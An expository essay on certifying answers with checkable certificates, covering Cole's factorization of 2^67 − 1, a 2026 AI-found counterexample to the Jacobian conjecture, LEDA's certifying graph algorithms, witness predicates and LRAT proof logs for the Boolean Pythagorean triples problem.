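# Checking the certificate instead of trusting how an answer was found

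## Certificates, checkers and what need not be trusted

In mathematics and computer science, a certificate is evidence that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm the answer without repeating the work of finding it. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) trace this old practice back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check for multiplications. Certificates matter more now that computer programs, including AI models, produce answers whose derivations few people could follow.

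The number 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, makes a small example. Marin Mersenne, a French friar, included it in a list of supposed primes in 1644. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, a product of smaller numbers, but as PrimePages' *193707721* records, Lucas did so without finding the factors. Those came from the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*:

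2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole's search was long. He first worked out that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 on division by 1,608, and sifted the first sixteen million numbers without finding one. He then tried to write 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a difference of two squares, x² − y², because such a difference factors into (x − y)(x + y). In the family of candidates that contained the solution, successive values of x were 1,323,536,760 apart. The solution was x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, whose difference and sum are the two factors.

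According to the mathematician E. T. Bell, Cole said the work took him "three years of Sundays" and presented the result by silently multiplying the factors at the blackboard. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, warns that Bell seems to be the only source for the three years and that historians distrust most of Bell's stories. But checking the result clearly takes only minutes with a pencil, because multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one requires 108 single-digit products and some addition.

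Lucas had also announced, again without factors, that 2⁸⁹ − 1 seemed to be composite, but it is prime. Readers of his two announcements could tell which was correct only by redoing the calculations, whereas Cole's readers could check his result by multiplying the factors he gave.

### The terms and the central argument

The generator is whatever produces an answer and its certificate. Here it was Cole, but it could also be a program or an AI model. The certificate in this case is the pair of factors. The checker is the procedure that takes a claim and a certificate and accepts or rejects. Here it multiplies the factors and compares the product with 2⁶⁷ − 1.

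A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, whatever certificate comes with it. It is complete if every true claim of the kind it checks has some certificate that it accepts. For the claim "N is composite", the certificate can be two whole numbers larger than 1, which the checker accepts if their product is N. This checker is sound because any such product is composite, and complete because every composite number is such a product. Either property can hold without the other, and a checker with only one may be useless. For example, a program that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

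The case for certificates depends only on the checker's soundness. A sound checker never accepts a false claim, whatever certificate it is given, so any claim it accepts is true. We need not assume anything about the generator. Cole could have guessed the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, or copied them from somebody who was trying to mislead the Society, and the number would still be composite.

Completeness affects whether the user gets an answer at all. McConnell and colleagues point out that a user need not know why a certificate always exists or how the program computes it, only why this certificate proves this answer. They therefore ask for both a simple checker and an easily understood reason why the certificate proves the answer. They also note that when a checker rejects a certificate, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and only the certificate defective. A rejection therefore leaves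 the claim unproved but does not refute it.

### A counterexample from 2026

The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem, shows the same division of labor. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a point such as (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is a single polynomial computed from the map's partial derivatives. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible within a small neighborhood. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

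In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a map in three dimensions that refutes it, and credited the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A checker has to compute two things. The first is the determinant of the 3×3 matrix of partial derivatives. When the checker expands it, every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2. This is easy to see at the origin, where the rows of the matrix are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). But the claim covers every point, so the checker has to do the calculation symbolically.

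The other computation checks a collision, which is a pair of points with the same image. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the image is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Substituting the point (0, 0, −1/4) also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Since two points share an image, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* adds that it fails in every higher dimension, since one can append coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

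Finding the map was harder than checking it. Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For polynomials of this degree, the determinant could have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients must all vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map.

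Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that by the next morning in London somebody had checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies mathematical proofs. The Monash Lens article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted that there were at that stage no public details of how Alpöge had prompted the model or what its output looked like. Nobody needed them to accept the result. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician whom Alpöge credits with suggesting the problem, told Roytburg that one could check that the map was correct, but that there was no story to tell about it. In his post, Tao tried to supply one after the fact by deriving the map from the multiplication of a linear and a quadratic polynomial.

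Philosophers of science distinguish the discovery of a claim (how someone came upon it) from its justification (what shows that it is right). A comment in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), which preserves discussions among Lean users, gives the example of an AI system's formal proof of an olympiad answer, which establishes that (1, 1) is the only solution but leaves out how anyone might have guessed it.

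### What remains trusted

Even when the generator need not be trusted, checking a certificate still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an acceptance to mean that the claim is true. For Cole's product, this is little more than doing the arithmetic correctly and having the right number. When a computer does the checking, the base includes the checking program, the compiler, the hardware, the axioms and the statement itself.

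Readers can easily overlook that they are also trusting the theorem's statement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked Alpöge's map in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They defined differentiation as a set of rules for rewriting expressions, so that the determinant calculation would be a theorem about polynomials. They also proved that these rules give the ordinary partial derivatives of complex analysis, so readers need not take that on trust. Their definitions of "polynomial map" and "invertible" remain in the trusted base, and a skeptical reader has to check them.

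In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described what such a reading involves. Mathew had sent him a 12-page AI-written argument that a question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry had a negative answer. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a version in Lean. Four hours later Mathew had a 1,076-line version, also written by an AI. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the theorem's statement used only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of definitions, that it asserted that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled. He did not read the proof, but he quickly scanned it for harmful commands. Lean is a programming language, so a file in it can contain commands that delete a user's data, and soundness does not protect against that.

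The checker is also a program, so somebody has to check it too. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, answers that this regress can stop at a checker small enough for a person to verify by hand, a requirement known as the de Bruijn criterion. Barendregt adds that even a small checker cannot settle whether a mathematical description matches what people wanted. A proof connects one such description with another, so people must judge the match by inspection.

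### Yes-answers and no-answers

Not every true answer has a usable certificate. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by difficulty, makes this precise for problems with yes-or-no answers. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a checker can test quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checker's running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial q and a fast test R such that the answer for input x is yes exactly when some certificate w of length at most q(|x|) passes R(x, w). "Exactly" covers both soundness (if some w passes, the answer is yes) and completeness (if the answer is yes, some w passes). The class coNP is defined the same way, but with certificates for no-answers.

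The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables by "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values. If the answer is yes, that choice is the certificate, and the checker substitutes the values into the formula. If the answer is no, all 2ⁿ choices for n variables fail. With 100 variables that is about 1.27 × 10³⁰ choices, so a list of every failure would be far too long to write down.

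Some no-answers have short certificates. If a formula requires both *a* and not-*a*, those two requirements are enough to show that it is unsatisfiable. It is not known whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate of some kind. If every one does, NP and coNP are the same class, because every problem in NP translates into satisfiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the view that they differ as widely believed but unproved. In practice, solver programs write step-by-step proof logs that serve as certificates for no-answers, but these logs can be enormous.

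Factoring is unusual in having short certificates for both yes and no answers. Suppose the question is whether n has a factor larger than 1 and no larger than m. If the answer is yes, such a factor is the certificate. If the answer is no, the certificate is the complete factorization of n into primes, all of them larger than m. The checker multiplies the primes together and tests that each is prime, for which a fast method exists. Because a number has only one prime factorization, every factor of n other than 1 must then be larger than m. Cole's product certifies that 2⁶⁷ − 1 has a factor below 200 million and, once both numbers in the product have been tested for primality, that it has none between 1 and 193,707,721. This is why Cole found no factor when he sifted the first sixteen million numbers.

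The Jacobian conjecture is similarly lopsided, although it falls outside these classes because it is a single question about infinitely many maps. One map was enough to refute it in three dimensions. No one has found a counterexample in the plane, and a proof there would have to cover every pair of polynomials. According to MathWorld, any counterexample in the plane must involve a polynomial of degree at least 108, which leaves infinitely many pairs to exclude.

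### When the checker makes mistakes

The central argument assumes perfect soundness. To see what happens without it, let p be the share of submitted claims that are true and come with a valid certificate, and assume for simplicity that all other submissions are false. Let e be the chance that the checker accepts a false one. Out of N submissions it then accepts pN true claims and (1 − p)eN false ones, so the share of falsehoods among the accepted claims is

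P(false | accepted) = (1 − p)e / ((1 − p)e + p)

If e is one in a million and half of the submissions are good (p = 0.5), about one accepted claim in a million is false. With the same e, if only one submission in a hundred is good (p = 0.01), about one accepted claim in 10,100 is false. The checker is the same program in both cases, so the difference comes from the generator, which enters the calculation through p.

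Human refereeing shows how much this can matter when e is larger. In November 2004 the algebraist Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the Jacobian conjecture in the plane. He acknowledged at least five published incorrect proofs and countless other failed attempts, but said he had spent about one hundred hours checking every detail and pronounced the argument correct, in a message forwarded to a public newsgroup in Agol (2004), *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. Dean then found a hole in the proof, according to an update to Woit (2004), *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture*. Nobody has measured p and e for such cases, but if one attempted proof in a hundred is right and a careful expert passes one wrong proof in twenty, the formula makes 83 percent of the approved proofs false. That would be a fair reason for mathematicians to stay skeptical after an expert approves a proof.

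So far e has been a fixed number, which is misleading for an ordinary checking program. Such a program always gives the same verdict on the same input, so its error rate depends on what the generator submits. A rate measured on accidental mistakes may not hold for a generator that searches for faulty certificates the checker will accept. Suppose each faulty certificate has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being accepted. A generator with its own copy of the checker can test a million of them and submit only one that passes. It will find one about 63 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent of the time with five million tries. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a program that keeps whatever the checker accepts is already searching in this way. Real checkers have had errors that such a search could find, as a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture demonstrated.

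For claims from such a generator, e approaches 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − p. With p = 0.5, half of the accepted claims are false, and with p = 0.01, 99 percent are. The user would face the same proportions with no checker. The share of false claims among the accepted ones stays at zero for every generator only when e = 0. At any higher value, the user has to ask how often the generator is right and whether it has been searching for the checker's mistakes.

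## Graph algorithms that prove each answer: the LEDA library

LEDA, the Library of Efficient Data Types and Algorithms, is a collection of programs for solving problems about graphs and geometry. The computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher started it in 1989. A graph is a network of points, called vertices, some of which are connected by edges. From 1991 the library included a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any edges crossing. The program followed a well-known algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan, and its developers had tested it on only a few graphs. In 1993 Mehlhorn and Näher heard from a researcher who had drawn a graph without crossings that the program classified as non-planar. They took some days to find the bug.

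McConnell and colleagues, who include Mehlhorn and Näher, write that the algorithm was correct and the error was in the programming. They add that users had accepted the answer "non-planar" partly because they knew the algorithm was correct. The program supplied an embedding with every yes-answer but nothing with a no-answer, so users could not easily check a no-answer. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form that users can easily check, and they rewrote many of LEDA's programs accordingly. In his talk *Certifying Algorithms* (2014), Mehlhorn called the concept old but claimed that he and Näher were the first, in 1995, to make it the design principle of a large library.

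### Two-coloring and planarity

A graph is two-colorable if each vertex can be colored red or blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. The certificate for a yes-answer is the coloring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of each edge have different colors. The certificate for a no-answer is an odd cycle, a closed route along an odd number of edges. Colors have to alternate along the route, so after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colors.

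The usual algorithm needs only a small change to produce both certificates. In each connected piece of the graph, it colors one vertex red, its neighbors blue, their uncolored neighbors red, and so on. The certifying version also records which neighbor each vertex got its color from. If an edge joins two vertices of the same color, the program follows the records back from both ends until the routes meet. The routes are either both even or both odd in length, so together with that edge they form an odd cycle.

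For planarity, the obvious certificate of a yes-answer is a drawing, but testing a drawing for crossings quickly is itself difficult. LEDA's certificate is a list, for each vertex, of its edges in counterclockwise order. The checker travels along an edge to its far end, leaves by the next edge on that vertex's list, and continues until it is back where it started. It repeats this until it has used every edge once in each direction. If a connected graph has n vertices and m edges and the checker finds f such tours, the lists describe a planar drawing exactly when

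n + f = m + 2

This is Euler's formula. In a planar drawing, each tour goes around one region of the sheet, counting the outside as a region. For example, a triangle with a fourth vertex in the middle, joined to all three corners, has four vertices and six edges. The correct lists give four tours, and 4 + 4 = 6 + 2. If a faulty generator reverses the order of the edges at the middle vertex, three of the tours merge into one, leaving two. The checker then rejects the certificate because 4 + 2 does not equal 6 + 2, even though the graph is planar.

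The certificate that a graph is not planar relies on a theorem that Kazimierz Kuratowski published in 1930. Every non-planar graph contains a copy of one of two small graphs, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. One is K₅, five vertices all joined to each other, and the other is K₃,₃, three vertices each joined to the same three others. The certificate lists the paths that make up the copy. The checker confirms that these paths exist in the graph, connect the right vertices and meet only at their ends.

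Euler's formula also explains why such a copy rules out a planar drawing. In a planar drawing of K₅, which has ten edges, each edge would border at most two regions and each region would have at least three edges. That allows at most six regions, but the formula requires seven. K₃,₃ has nine edges and no triangles, so each region would need at least four edges. That allows at most four regions, but the formula requires five. Users need only this easy half of Kuratowski's theorem, not the hard half, which is that every non-planar graph contains such a copy.

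Fast methods for finding these copies existed in 1993, but Mehlhorn and Näher thought them too complicated to implement. Their first solution went through the edges and deleted each one whose removal left the graph non-planar, until only a copy of K₅ or K₃,₃ remained. This took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, whereas the test alone took time proportional to the size. They later developed a method as fast as the test. LEDA's planarity module has about 900 lines of code, and its two checkers have 130 together.

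### Greatest common divisors and linear programs

Suppose a program answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Its certificate is a pair of integers, 4 and −5, for which

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The checker tests this equation and whether 18 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger than 18, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side. Both tests are necessary because 36 equals 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 but does not divide 198, and 9 divides both numbers but is not their greatest common divisor.

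The multipliers come from Euclid's algorithm, which here computes the remainders 54, 36 and 18. Since 18 = 54 − 36 and 36 = 198 − 3 × 54, we get 18 = 4 × 54 − 198. Replacing 54 by 252 − 198 gives the equation above.

Linear programming asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear limits, and its certificates are also multipliers. Suppose we want to maximize 2x + 3y, where x and y are at least zero and

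- x + y ≤ 4
- x + 3y ≤ 6

A solver returns the point (3, 1), where the value is 9. It is easy to confirm that this point satisfies the limits, but a better one might exist. The certificate that none does consists of the multipliers 3/2 and 1/2. Multiplying the first limit by 3/2 and the second by 1/2, and adding them, gives

2x + 3y ≤ (3/2) × 4 + (1/2) × 6 = 9

Every permitted point therefore has a value of at most 9. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

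In general, the problem is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where A is a matrix and b, c and x are vectors. The certificate is a vector u ≥ 0 with uᵀA ≥ cᵀ, so every x that meets the constraints satisfies cᵀx ≤ uᵀAx ≤ uᵀb. If cᵀx = uᵀb, then x is optimal. The theorem that every optimal solution has such a u is harder to prove, but again the user doesn't need it.

Real solvers compute with rounded numbers, so the two sides are rarely exactly equal. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy that uses the solver only to identify which limits and variables determine the optimum, then recomputes everything else in exact fractions. In the example, both limits hold with equality, so the checker solves x + y = 4 and x + 3y = 6 for the point, and u + v = 2 and u + 3v = 3 for the multipliers. Bounds from linear programming also helped researchers certify an optimal traveling-salesman tour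 through 85,900 cities.

A certificate can also prove that a problem has no solution. Version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica returned 2 when asked for the smallest x satisfying both x = 1 and x = 2. A certifying program would instead have returned the multipliers −1 and 1, which combine the two equations into the contradiction 0 = 1.

### Witness predicates

To cover all these cases with one definition, McConnell and colleagues write x for the input, y for the output and w for the witness, their word for a certificate. A precondition φ(x) specifies which inputs are legal, and a postcondition ψ(x, y) specifies when y is a correct output for x. The program may also output the symbol ⊥, meaning that the input is illegal. A strong witness predicate W is a test on triples such that, for all x, y and w:

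- if W(x, y, w) holds and y is ⊥, then φ(x) is false
- if W(x, y, w) holds and y is an ordinary output, then ψ(x, y) is true

These two conditions express soundness. The definition adds two informal requirements. W must be easy to evaluate, since otherwise it could simply be ψ, and checking an answer could mean solving the problem again. The two implications must also have a simple proof. Otherwise the witness could be a record of the program's run, and the user would have to prove the program correct to learn anything from it.

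A strongly certifying algorithm halts on every input and returns an output and a witness that pass this test. A certifying algorithm also always halts, but for an ordinary output its witness proves only that either the input was illegal or the output is correct. One example is binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Its witness for "not in the list" is a pair of neighboring entries, one smaller and one larger than the number. In the list 5, 1, 8, a search for 5 looks at 1, then at 8, and reports that 5 is absent, with 1 and 8 as the witness. The answer is wrong, but the witness is valid because the list is not sorted. Detecting every unsorted list would require reading the whole list, and binary search is useful because it is faster than that.

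A weakly certifying algorithm may run forever on illegal inputs. One example is a program that requires a satisfiable logical formula as input and tries random assignments until one satisfies it. When every input is legal, the three definitions are equivalent.

### Which programs can be made certifying

The survey reports more than a hundred known certifying algorithms, including ones for all the usual problems in an introductory course. It also proves that, if every input is legal, any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a strongly certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. The witness consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. The checker verifies the proof and replays the run. If some inputs are illegal, the same construction gives a weakly certifying version.

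Ordinary certification is sometimes impossible. One example is the task of running a given program s on a given input, with the precondition that s halts on it. Simply running s accomplishes this, but a certifying version H must halt on every pair of program and input, including those where s would run forever. Suppose H exists, and let P be a program that takes a text s, computes H(s, s) and outputs something different. P always halts because H does. Now run P on its own text, p. Since P halts on p, the precondition holds, and H(p, p) must equal P's output on p. But P was built to output something different from H(p, p), so H cannot exist.

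The positive theorem has little practical value, as McConnell and colleagues admit. It requires the correctness proof that certificates are meant to make unnecessary, and its checker repeats all the work. Mehlhorn said in 2014 that the opposite ought to be true, but that the theorem had held for every formalization he tried. This suggests that "easy to check" needs a stricter definition. One option is to require that a checker can test the certificate in polynomial time, but this would confine the method to problems in both NP and coNP and exclude the traveling-salesman certificate.

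Checking adds almost nothing to the running time for two-coloring and network flows, but certification multiplies the running time of planarity testing by a factor between two and ten. The survey also proves a lower bound for checking a priority queue, a data structure that stores items and returns the smallest on request. Any checker that catches the queue's errors immediately must make at least (1/5)n log n comparisons for n insertions followed by n removals, which is about as much work as sorting the items. A checker that may report errors later needs only a constant amount of extra work per request on average.

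### Programs that check their work

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began a theory of program checking that mostly did without certificates. Their checkers make random choices and may run the program under test on further inputs. A checker accepts with high probability if the program is correct on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the input in question. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject. McConnell and colleagues object that these checkers can be complicated programs themselves, yet the theory assumes they are correct.

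In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a random check that needs no certificate. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B in arithmetic modulo 2, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² steps for n × n matrices, far fewer than the usual ways of multiplying them. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible vectors reveal it, so the chance that twenty independent vectors all miss the error is less than one in a million. This bound holds for every wrong C, so searching for a deceptive matrix does not help a generator that cannot predict the vectors. If it submits enough wrong matrices, though, one may eventually pass.

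### Testing, proving and a faulty checker

Ordinary testing compares a program's output with a known answer, which limits it to a small set of inputs. A certifying program can be tested on every input, including during normal use. Writing checkers also exposed unstated assumptions in LEDA. For example, an early program for finding a graph's biconnected components assumed that no vertex was isolated.

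Proving a whole program correct gives a stronger guarantee than checking a certificate, because the proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. A certificate covers one answer, and when the checker rejects it, the user has found a bug but still has no reliable answer. But whole-program proofs take much more work. *GCD* (2026) verifies the extended greatest-common-divisor code in the programming language Go. The work required correcting both the code and the proof and proving eight lemmas, most of them about nonlinear integer arithmetic. The verification also shows that the function always terminates, which checking individual answers cannot show.

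The difference is larger for maximum matching, the problem of choosing as many edges as possible so that no two share a vertex. Jack Edmonds found both an efficient algorithm and a certificate in 1965. The certificate gives each vertex a whole-number label, such that every edge either touches a vertex labeled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label, 2 or higher. If nᵢ vertices have label i, no matching has more than

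n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

edges, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each edge of a matching uses up either a vertex labeled 1 or two vertices that share a higher label. A matching that reaches the bound is therefore as large as possible. LEDA's matching program has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

Even a checker this short can be wrong. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) reports that the version printed in Mehlhorn and Näher's book on LEDA never tested whether the chosen edges were a matching. In a triangle, any two edges share a vertex, so the largest matching has one edge. But if two vertices have label 1 and the third has label 0, the labels are valid and the bound is 2, so a checker without that test would accept two edges as a maximum matching.

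Until 2011, Mehlhorn's position was that checkers are simple enough to trust. The omission shows why simplicity was not enough. Alkassar and colleagues rewrote the matching checker in C and used VCC, an automatic verifier for C, to prove that the code accepts exactly those inputs that meet the stated conditions. They proved Edmonds's bound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also had to show that the arrays and pointers in the C program correspond to the abstract graphs in the theorem.

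*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) applied the approach to several typical LEDA problems. A later version translated the C code into Isabelle and did all the proofs there. Mehlhorn said that users then had to trust only Isabelle's kernel, but they must also trust the compiler and the hardware.

The 2011 article called formal verification of complex algorithms infeasible with the technology of the day, but this is no longer true. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reported a largely finished verification of Edmonds's matching algorithm, and *A Formal Correctness Proof of Edmonds' Blossom Shrinking Algorithm* followed in 2024. In *IsaGraphLib* (2026), a library of verified graph algorithms, the part specific to Edmonds's algorithm takes up 10,460 lines, not counting running-time analysis or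 executable versions. These are lines of proof, so they are not directly comparable with the 26 lines of the checker, which also needed a proof. The case for certificates now rests more on the effort they save than on whether full verification is feasible. Someone who writes a faster matching program can keep using the same verified checker instead of proving the new program correct from scratch.

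### The missing certificate for 3-connectivity

For some problems, it was hard to find a certificate that a program could produce quickly. One example is testing whether a graph is 3-connected, which means that it has more than three vertices and stays in one piece when any two are removed. Hopcroft and Tarjan published a complicated test in 1973 that ran in time proportional to the graph's size. In 2000, Carsten Gutwenger and Petra Mutzel implemented it, found that it wrongly classified some graphs as 3-connected, and published a correction. A certificate would have exposed this flaw in the algorithm as readily as it would a programming error.

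An algorithm can certify that a graph is not 3-connected by giving two vertices whose removal splits it. Certifying that a graph is 3-connected was harder. In 2010 the best certifying algorithms took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices, and McConnell and colleagues listed finding a faster one among their favorite open problems.

Schmidt, in *Contractions, Removals and How to Certify 3-Connectivity in Linear Time*, solved it. The certificate is a recipe for building the graph. In one form, it starts from four vertices all joined to each other, a graph that is 3-connected, and uses three operations:

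- add an edge between two existing vertices
- place a new vertex on an edge and join it to a vertex that is not an end of that edge
- place new vertices on two edges that do not have the same two ends, and join the new vertices

Each operation turns a 3-connected graph into another 3-connected graph, so a checker only has to carry out the sequence of operations and compare the result with the input. A graph with n vertices and m edges needs exactly m − n − 2 operations. David Barnette and Branko Grünbaum had proved decades earlier that every 3-connected graph has such a sequence. Schmidt found a way to compute it in time proportional to the number of edges.

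Schmidt also made no-answers easier to check. A checker given only the two vertices would have to explore the rest of the graph to see whether removing them disconnects it. Schmidt's program instead colors one of the resulting pieces red and the other remaining vertices green. The checker then confirms that at most two vertices have no color, that both colors occur, and that no edge joins a red vertex to a green one.

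## A 200-terabyte proof log: the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

The certificates in LEDA are rarely much larger than the graphs they concern. For unsatisfiable formulas, no known kind of certificate is always short, and one came to almost 200 terabytes. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used it in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5.

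The question was whether one can color every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has a single color. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer, and the best earlier result was a coloring of the numbers up to 7,664. Heule and colleagues proved that a suitable coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825, so no such coloring of all positive whole numbers exists.

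The coloring for 7,824 is the certificate, and a computer can check it against every triple in a second. The result for 7,825 has no similar certificate, because all of the more than 10²³⁵⁵ possible colorings fail.

### From triples to clauses

Heule and colleagues translated the problem into a formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. The variable xᵢ is true if the number i is red and false if it is blue. Each triple contributes two clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For 3, 4 and 5 the clauses are

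- x₃ or x₄ or x₅
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅

For each triple, the first clause rules out coloring all three numbers blue, and the second rules out coloring all three red. There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. It has only 6,494 variables because the other numbers belong to no triple in this range.

Most modern solvers alternate between guessing and unit propagation. The solver guesses a value for some variable and looks for clauses in which all literals but one are now false. The remaining literal must be true, which may force the values of other variables. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the solver has reached a conflict. It then works out a new clause that rules out the guesses responsible, adds it to the formula and withdraws one or more guesses. If it reaches a conflict with no guesses left to withdraw, the formula is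 unsatisfiable. The proof log is the list of clauses that the solver added.

### A complete log in two lines

A small formula shows the whole process:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

If a is false, clause 1 forces b to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false. So a must be true, and "a" becomes clause 5. Clause 3 now forces b to be true, which makes both literals of clause 4 false. This conflict involved no guess, so the log can end with the empty clause, which has no literals, so no assignment satisfies it.

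In LRAT, a format for such logs, a is 1, b is 2 and a minus sign means "not". The complete log is

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, whose only literal is 1. The first zero ends the clause, and the 1 and 2 after it are hints, which are the clauses to use, in order. The last zero ends the line. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, and its hints are clauses 5, 3 and 4.

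To check the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then leaves only b, so b must be true. That leaves no literal in clause 2 that can be true, so the checker accepts the line. If the hints had been 1 and 3, it would have rejected the line, because clause 3 produces no conflict when a is false. The clause "a" would still follow from the formula, but the checker uses only the hints in the log.

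### RUP, RAT, DRAT and LRAT

Both steps in the example have a property called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. A clause C is RUP for a formula F if setting every literal of C to false leads to a conflict by unit propagation alone. Any assignment that satisfies F then also satisfies C.

Solvers also use steps that do not follow from the formula. In the Pythagorean problem, swapping red and blue turns any valid coloring into another one, so Heule and colleagues could assume that 2,520 is red. They chose that number because it occurs most often in the formula. If the formula had any solutions, this assumption would discard half of them and keep the rest.

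The RAT property (resolution asymmetric tautology) allows steps of this sort. A clause C is RAT on one of its literals x if, for every clause D in the formula that contains not-x, the clause made up of C and the rest of D is RUP. Take the formula

1. a or b
2. not a or b

and add the clause "a". It does not follow, since a could be false and b true. But only clause 2 contains not-a, and combining "a" with the rest of clause 2 gives "a or b", which is clause 1. The step is therefore valid, and its LRAT line is `3 1 0 -2 1 0`, where −2 marks the clause under examination and the final 1 is the hint for it.

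RAT steps are safe because they keep a satisfiable formula satisfiable. If an assignment satisfies F but not C, changing x to true makes C true. Only clauses containing not-x could become false. For each such clause D, the combined clause was true before the change and every literal of C was false, so some literal of D other than not-x was true. That literal is still true, so D holds too.

A DRAT log is a sequence of such additions and clause deletions (the D in DRAT). Deleting a clause removes a constraint, so it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Deletions keep the formula small and can make a RAT step possible by removing a clause that would have blocked it.

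A DRAT log lists clauses without hints, so its checker must search for the clause that forces each next value. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2017) notes that a single step can require propagating thousands of unit clauses. Fast checkers therefore use much the same intricate data structures as solvers. LRAT removes this search by adding hints that name the clauses to use. For each hint, the checker deletes the false literals from the named clause. If no literals remain, the checker has found a conflict. If one remains, that literal becomes true, and if two or more remain, the checker rejects the line. For a RAT step, the checker must also scan the formula to confirm that the log includes every clause containing not-x.

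Solvers usually write DRAT logs, and an unverified program called DRAT-trim adds the hints that LRAT requires. It works backward from the empty clause and drops unnecessary steps, so it can produce a valid LRAT log from a faulty DRAT log if the proof does not need the faulty steps. No one has to trust DRAT-trim, because the LRAT checker examines its output.

### One million cases

The Pythagorean formula was too hard to solve in one piece, so Heule, Kullmann and Marek divided it into exactly one million cases, called cubes, each fixing the values of 12 to 49 variables. A solver then refuted each cube separately. The complete log has three parts: the changes that simplified the original formula, the refutations of the cubes, and a proof that the cubes cover every possible assignment. Without the last part, a valid coloring could exist in a case that nobody had examined.

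With the splitting program's default settings, the work would have taken an estimated 300,000 CPU hours. Manually adjusting what the paper calls "magic constants" reduced this to 35,000, or about two days on 800 processor cores. Nobody has to justify those constants, because a bad choice would have slowed the search but could not have made an incorrect log pass the check. Checking the logs took another 16,000 CPU hours.

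The logs were too large to share, filling 14 terabytes even after compression, so Heule, Kullmann and Marek published 68 gigabytes of cubes instead. Anyone with about 13,000 CPU hours can use the cubes to regenerate the logs and then check them.

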